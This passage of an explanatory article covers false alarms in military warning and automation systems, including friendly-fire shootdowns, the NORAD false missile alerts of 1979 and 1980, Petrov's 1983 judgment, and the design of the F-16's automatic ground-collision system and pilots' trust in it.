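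The investigation held the Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly when a commander is making a mistake). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

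Equipment contributed too. A navy officer told reporters that the software problem with IFF affected ships across the fleet, and the navy says it has spent over $55 million correcting such faults in Aegis, these warships' combat system. Investigators have not published any finding that Aegis classified the jets as missiles or fired by itself. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from the computer, whereas people on the Gettysburg seem to have misidentified the jets without one.

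### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, during an American campaign against Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

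*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) cites an American official, quoted in the Wall Street Journal, who said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved. Many people had at first assumed that a ground battery such as Patriot was responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (The War Zone, 2026) describes unconfirmed video of an attack at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three.

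If that account is right, the pilot was close enough to see his target, and a false alarm from an automated classifier is not an obvious explanation. But pilots can also make mistakes at close range. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after misidentifying them by sight, killing 26 people. The Kuwaiti pilot may have expected Iranian fighters, or a controller on the ground may have directed him to the wrong aircraft.

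Kuwait's pilots in 2026 had enemy aircraft to worry about, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, whose enemy's air force was not flying. Qatar shot down two Iranian strike aircraft in the same week. An unidentified aircraft was therefore more likely to be hostile over the Gulf in 2026 than over Kuwait in 2003, though friendly flights may still have far outnumbered enemy ones.

Nobody has published a finding on why the Kuwaitis misidentified the F-15Es. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that US congressional researchers count all three as losses to friendly fire, but that public information still didn't fully explain the error. There is also no published finding on why another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The military is still investigating, according to *U.S. military explains cause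 of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

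## Missile early warning: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who knew that Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, the officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States never saw one, so every attack alert they received was false. They still had to treat each alert as possibly true. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take far less.

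### Seven conferences a day

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), American satellites detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two respond to different physical effects, few things other than a missile should set off both. For example, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes a radar in Greenland that reported an attack in 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon. An infrared satellite could not have detected those echoes.

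The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. They also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

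When something needed evaluating, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
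| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven display conferences a day, and one in 26 concerned a possible threat. Hart and Goldwater attribute many of the routine ones to the low threshold the satellites needed to avoid missing a launch. Others followed changes to the sensors' positions or settings.

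Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 sensors correctly detected four missiles that Soviet forces had fired in training, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The other two conferences followed faults in NORAD's own computers.

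### Test data on the live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and both Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. SAC's screens showed it too. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

The 1979 false alarm came from software that simulated a missile attack, which NORAD was using to test its new computers. According to many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

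During the alert, crews in charge of Minuteman nuclear missiles got a preliminary warning, and ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Officers asked the radar sites directly, and the radars had detected no missiles. Officials also discounted the attack because satellite data had not confirmed it after six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset, but aircraft still took off.

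### Random twos

The June 1980 fault was in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. To show that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty circuit, which cost 46 cents according to GAO (1985), began changing some of the zeros to twos at random.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert. The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs that night from declassified records that don't entirely agree:

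| Eastern time | What the screens showed | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2:27 | | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:29 | SAC: nothing | Crews stopped engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
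| 2:39 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported no attack |
| 2:58 | | The last alert ended |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds that the sensors' readings appeared on the same boards as the false figures. NORAD's screen received its data by another route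 and never showed the false missiles, so its officers could rule out an attack but couldn't see what was alarming everyone else.

The alert still lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer convened the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this explanation too generous, since NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier. It argues that the officers kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the display.

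Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. In this account, one minute before Brzezinski was going to phone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the alarm to the exercise tapes of November 1979, but that alarm came in the morning rather than at night. The hour fits the June 1980 alarm better, and his second-hand account may have merged the two.

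NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault reappeared on 6 June. SAC started its aircraft engines again, but NORAD said within minutes that it had no confidence in the data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that the incident did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the false alarms to faulty operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Senators Hart and Goldwater had complained that federal purchasing rules kept NORAD's computers out of date, but GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It found that the computer upgrade was five years late because of divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were too weak for the job.

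Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for money for a separate test computer and did not get it. Afterwards it built a separate test site for $16 million, changed the format of the line-check message, and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts.

GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and had taken only reversible steps.

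### What a second kind of sensor is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a real surprise attack came once a century and that serious false alerts continued at the 1979 and 1980 rate of four in 18 months. There would be about 267 false alerts per century, so the chance that any given alert was real (the PPV) would be about 0.4%.

Whether to respond then depends on the benefit of responding to a real attack (B) and the harm of responding to a false alarm (C). Starting bomber engines did little harm and could save the bombers, which had only a few minutes to escape. At a PPV of 0.4%, starting the engines was worthwhile if saving the bombers mattered more than avoiding 267 needless starts.

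If a country launches nuclear missiles on a false alarm, the harm (C) is a nuclear war that nobody had started. The benefit of launching during a real attack (B) is smaller than it may seem, because a launch doesn't stop the incoming missiles and only uses the country's own missiles before they are destroyed. Odom argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a rapid launch, which would in any case hit "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive (2019). If C is ten times B, launching is justified only if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 91%.

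A second sensor can supply that much certainty. Suppose that the radars would detect 99% of real mass attacks and would falsely report one in 1 of every 10,000 ten-minute periods, or about five times a year:

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Satellite alert, missiles not yet within the radars' view | 0.4% |
| Satellite alert, radars also report an attack | 97% |
| Satellite alert, radars see nothing when they should | 1 in 27,000 |

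It was therefore right to demand confirmation, at least for any irreversible step. Even 97% would not be enough if C were 100 times B.

The calculation depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one false alert in ten came from a fault that affected both reports, confirmation would raise the chance of a real attack only to about 4%. Simulated data or a bad circuit can affect both reports by corrupting the summary compiled from the sensors' readings. In both incidents, officers reached the right conclusion by checking the sensors' own readings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such separate check.

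Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union and the far northern radars gave about 15, so in a real attack, waiting for the radars to confirm the warning would have used up roughly half the time the president had. For submarine missiles, the late-1960s radars gave only three to seven minutes. Hart and Goldwater warned that such missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving commanders to rely on whatever was already airborne. Leaders who insisted on certainty might therefore have lost the means to give orders. SAC's practice of readying the bombers at once and leaving anything irreversible until later was a reasonable compromise.

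### Five missiles over Montana

The Soviet Union also had radars and satellites, but it had added the satellites to its warning system only in 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September that year, one of them raised an alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker south of Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. His screens showed the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false.

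In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give sunlight as the best guess at the cause. They worked out that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle.

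Almost all the evidence for Petrov's reasons comes from his own later interviews. Podvig (2025) describes documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent". In The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), Petrov said that the system was "raw", he expected a real attack to be massive, and ground radars showed nothing. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He was suspicious of how easily the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, and he thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50.

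The interviews also differ on whether the alarm went to the general staff automatically. The Washington Post reports that it did, while the BBC reports that Petrov held it back and then phoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Both accounts could be true if they describe different messages.

Petrov's best evidence that the alarm was false was the small number of missiles. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, but half of all false alarms would show that few, then seeing five missiles divides the odds of an attack by 50. He also had good reason to doubt the system because it was new and nobody yet knew what could fool it.

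The lack of radar detections was weak evidence that the alert was false. Petrov decided in under five minutes, and the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, at most 15 minutes before impact, so they would have shown nothing when he decided even in a real attack. The many checks the alert had passed were also weak evidence that it was real, because they presumably all used the same satellite's signal.

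If Petrov had been wrong, the radars would still have picked up the missiles, but Soviet leaders would have lost up to about 15 minutes of warning, the extra time the satellites were meant to provide. At odds of 50-50, the rule favors calling the alarm false only if wrongly telling the leaders of an attack is worse than losing that time. A false report does seem worse in a period when, according to a former CIA analyst, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was obsessed with the possibility of a surprise attack.

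It is less clear whether Petrov prevented a war. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union had adopted a launch-on-warning policy. The opposing view is that several higher levels of command would have examined the alarm, and that Soviet forces would not have fired until nuclear weapons exploded on their territory.

### Dulled or trained

With seven conferences a day, American duty officers had a lot of practice at dismissing alerts but none at recognizing an attack. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought this practice had done harm. He wrote in November 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He did not work in the command posts and gave no measurements.

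SAC ordered its crews to start engines about two minutes after the first false display on 3 June, and about as quickly on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. But Brown explained in his memo that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data to be ambiguous. Its speed is evidence that a standing order can prevent a cry-wolf effect, much as Manzey and colleagues recommend for alarms that people can't check, but it reveals little about how seriously the officers took the display. After the June alarms SAC changed the order, so that under most conditions the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the crews.

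NORAD launched ten fighters in response to the false alarm of November 1979 and none in June 1980. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that NORAD had learned something, but officers who had simply become less responsive to alarms would also have kept the fighters on the ground. Only a real attack or a realistic simulation could show which explanation is right.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether they could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Neither the senators nor Brown could point to a test of how officers would respond to a real attack after false alarms. The obvious test would be to show officers simulated attacks without telling them, but simulated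 data on live screens had caused the November 1979 false alarm.

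## The F-16's automatic ground-collision system: keeping unnecessary activations rare

Strategic Air Command's standing order meant the duty officer no longer decided the first response to a missile alert, but crews still had to start the engines. In the F-16 fighter, the US Air Force automated the whole response. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over the controls, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot.

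Most designers of alerts accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. The designers of Auto-GCAS instead treated false alarms as the worse error. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by NASA's project manager, Skoog, lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, prevent collisions. An unnecessary recovery, which engineers call a nuisance, breaks the second rule.

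### Warnings that pilots tuned out

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, busy, or unconscious after a hard turn. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that this was still the US Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses. They mainly blamed existing systems for giving so many nuisance warnings that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched them off.

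That is a general statement from engineers who were working on a replacement, not a measured response rate. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, report that a Pentagon safety council's study of 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. This fits a cry-wolf effect but doesn't prove one, because warnings can also fail when the pilot is unconscious or responds with the wrong manoeuvre. Niedober and colleagues also credit warning systems with greatly reducing such accidents in aviation generally.

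Pilots can check most ground warnings by looking outside or at their instruments, which is how they learn that so many are false. But a pilot who needs the warning has often lost their sense of where the ground is, so the check works badly when the warning is true.

### How the system decides

Engineers began work on Auto-GCAS in 1984, using a radar that measured height above the ground. In the early 1990s they switched to a digital terrain map, which can also show a mountain ahead. The system works in five steps:

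1. It uses the aircraft's navigation system to find its position on the map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings-level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, the load it carries and its available thrust.
3. It scans the map around that path and keeps only the highest ground at each distance, which reduces the terrain to a simple profile.
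4. It compares the path with the profile, leaving room for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
5. If waiting any longer would leave too little room, it flies the recovery, then returns control.

Throughout, separate checks look for faults, because the system should manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.

### The 1.5-second limit

Earlier attempts to define a nuisance activation had used height above the ground. In joint American and Swedish flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Engineers found that one measure, the time left before a hard recovery could no longer clear the ground, fitted all the conditions fairly well. Pilots accepted a hard recovery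 if it began with 1.5 seconds or less remaining.

A simple calculation shows why time works better than height. Suppose an F-16 is diving towards flat ground at 450 knots with its wings level, and the 5 g pull takes effect at once:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of waiting | Greatest height at which pilots would accept a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5 m | 30 m | 35 m |
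| 20° | 80 m | 120 m | 200 m |
| 45° | 390 m | 245 m | 630 m |

A warning set to sound below 630 metres would suit the steep dive but would sound throughout an ordinary low-level flight.

The next table shows what happens if the system acts earlier or later. Its last column is for a warning that leaves the recovery to the pilot, supposing that a surprised pilot takes 2 seconds to respond:

| Time left when the system acts | Automatic recovery | Warning to the pilot |
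|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Clears easily, but pilots call it unnecessary | In time, but pilots call it unnecessary |
| 2 s | Clears, but still too early for most pilots | Just in time, but still too early for most pilots |
| 1.5 s | Clears, and pilots accept it | Half a second too late |
| 0.5 s | Clears only if errors cost less than half a second | Too late |
| 0 s | Clears only if every prediction is exact | Too late |

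On these figures, no warning can come both early enough to save the aircraft and late enough for pilots to accept. An automatic recovery has a usable window of 1.5 seconds, which the engineers set as the limit for all the system's errors combined.

Waiting also makes the system better at telling the two kinds of dive apart (a higher d′), because pilots who are in control pull up in the meantime. Suppose the pilot has blacked out in one of 10,000 dives. If 2,000 alert pilots are still diving with 4 seconds left, only about one in 2,000 recoveries at that point would be necessary. If only two of them are still diving with 1.5 seconds left, one in three would be necessary.

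However, the limit came from test pilots who were expecting the terrain, and a pilot in combat may be comfortable with less room. The engineers also set it as a time, not as a permitted number of nuisance activations per flight hour.

### Testing it

According to Skoog's briefing, one research F-16 made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 evaluation pilots during 22 years of development. The system prevented the loss of that aircraft in 1995. For the final test programme, engineers simulated every run before flying it. Over smooth ground, they started with at least 4 seconds of reaction time so that the crew could recover if the system failed. They then cut this to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping if the crew became uncomfortable.

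That programme took 141 flight hours and produced more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. On the last flight the pilot flew so low that an engineer on board saw dirt coming off the desert floor, but the system did not activate unnecessarily.

Such tests can't show that nuisances are rare in service. Even if all 141 hours had passed without one, the true rate could have been as high as one in every 47 hours. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes to the predictions, the recoveries and the height margins. Engineers made these changes to protect pilots in more situations and to reduce nuisances further.

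### Ten aircraft and eleven pilots

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its later-model F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. That official count is old, and the total is probably higher now.

AFRL helped develop the system. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system, and some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves. The case for a save is strongest when the pilot was unconscious. Air Force Reserve Command describes a meeting at Edwards Air Force Base in California between the system's testers and a pilot it had saved, who was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. They met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in a similar crash in 2001, in a jet without the system.

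Defence Blog reported that more than 600 F-16s had Auto-GCAS by 2020. If all of them had carried it since 2014, that would be about 3,500 aircraft-years, or one save for every 350 aircraft-years. A warning that sounded unnecessarily just once a year in each aircraft would have produced about 350 false alarms for each save.

### What pilots trusted and what they switched off

Pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, so it protects only those willing to leave it on. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators, says the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" before it entered service.

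Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, a recovery that resembled their own training, and two chevrons on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. Like a graded alarm, the chevrons show how close the danger is.

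These pilots had helped to test the system, so they may have liked it more than others would. Lyons and colleagues went on to study pilots in ordinary units for three years. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Very mixed, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
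| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it off, while others turned it off for certain kinds of flying, such as formation flights, perhaps because a sudden 5 g climb beside another aircraft is dangerous. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots who kept their trust often attributed faults to hardware rather than to the system itself.

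Trust rose as stories of saves spread. Lyons calls a student's save, which was caught on video, the tipping point. Instructors also had pilots practise with a button that triggers a similar recovery on demand, so the manoeuvre became familiar. In the second year pilots began to worry about a new kind of nuisance, and by the third a fix was coming. These changes overlapped and there was no comparison group, so the surveys can't show how much each one mattered.

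The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced a recovery. If so, at least 26 pilots in the third-year sample had experienced one, and many more must have across the Air Force, whereas 10 aircraft had been credited as saved by mid-2020. Most activations were therefore not credited saves. Some will have been nuisances or faults, and in others the pilot would have pulled up just in time. Yet Ho and colleagues found, to their surprise, that activations did not harm the system's reputation.

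This differs from most of the laboratory experiments, where false alarms lowered trust. One reason may be that a nuisance activation takes a few seconds of an F-16 pilot's time and requires no decision. Pilots also heard about the true activations in vivid detail, whereas missile warning officers had never seen a true alert.

### Compliance, reliance and misses

Auto-GCAS doesn't depend on compliance, because it acts without the pilot. False alarms therefore can't make a pilot slow to recover, but they can lead the pilot to switch the system off. This helps explain why the designers were so strict about unnecessary activations and didn't let the system act much earlier, even though a spoiled bombing run is a far smaller loss than an aircraft and its pilot. Suppose that acting earlier would save 99 of every 100 threatened aircraft instead of 98, but that one pilot in 20 then flew with the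 system off. The number saved would fall to about 94.

Pilots' reliance on the system is a harder problem. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that three of the 15 test pilots thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he flew lower more comfortably because of it. The chevrons could encourage flying lower by showing how much room is left. Some testers wanted them off by default for that reason, while others argued that they let pilots pull up before the system does. Flying lower would cancel part of the safety gain, but nobody in these studies measured how low pilots flew.

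Pilots who rely on the system need to know what it can't do. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. The fault checks meant to stop wrong recoveries will presumably also block some necessary ones. The system would not detect a tower or cable missing from its map.

The largest group of misses is in aircraft without the system. Taiwan's defence ministry asked the US Air Force to speed up its version after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), and the two sides have been testing new software since July. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also fit the system to its jets.

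### Could a weapon work this way?

Patriot's automatic mode, like Auto-GCAS, acted unless a person stopped it. The most important difference is how much harm a mistaken action does. If an unnecessary recovery is a thousandth as bad as a crash, then by the rule for when a response is worthwhile, Auto-GCAS should recover whenever the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, firing is worthwhile only when the chance that the target is a missile is above 50%. Auto-GCAS can therefore do a great deal of good even if most of its recoveries are unnecessary, but a weapon that was wrong as often would mostly kill people it should not have fired on.

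Evidence is also harder to get for a weapon system than for Auto-GCAS. Auto-GCAS predicts the path of its own aircraft over ground that doesn't move. A weapon system has to identify other objects, whose operators may try to deceive it. In 2003, Patriot's computer misidentified an aircraft, partly because the aircraft's transponder wasn't working. Engineers could measure Auto-GCAS's nuisance activations by asking pilots to fly at a mountain, but they can't stage a realistic sample of an enemy's future attacks.

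Waiting until the last useful moment also works, at least in part, for other systems, and would probably have saved the Tornado. But somebody still has to decide then, and if they act on a false alarm, the action can't be undone.

Automation could more safely take over the steps before a shot than the shot itself. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a modified F-16 used infrared data to guide itself into intercept positions against another jet. A pilot can abandon a wrong intercept at any point before firing. Automatically holding fire when a target returns a valid "friend" reply would also be closer to Auto-GCAS than automatically firing, because a soldier can usually still shoot a few seconds later. That isn't true if the target is an enemy standing beside a friend and about to fire.
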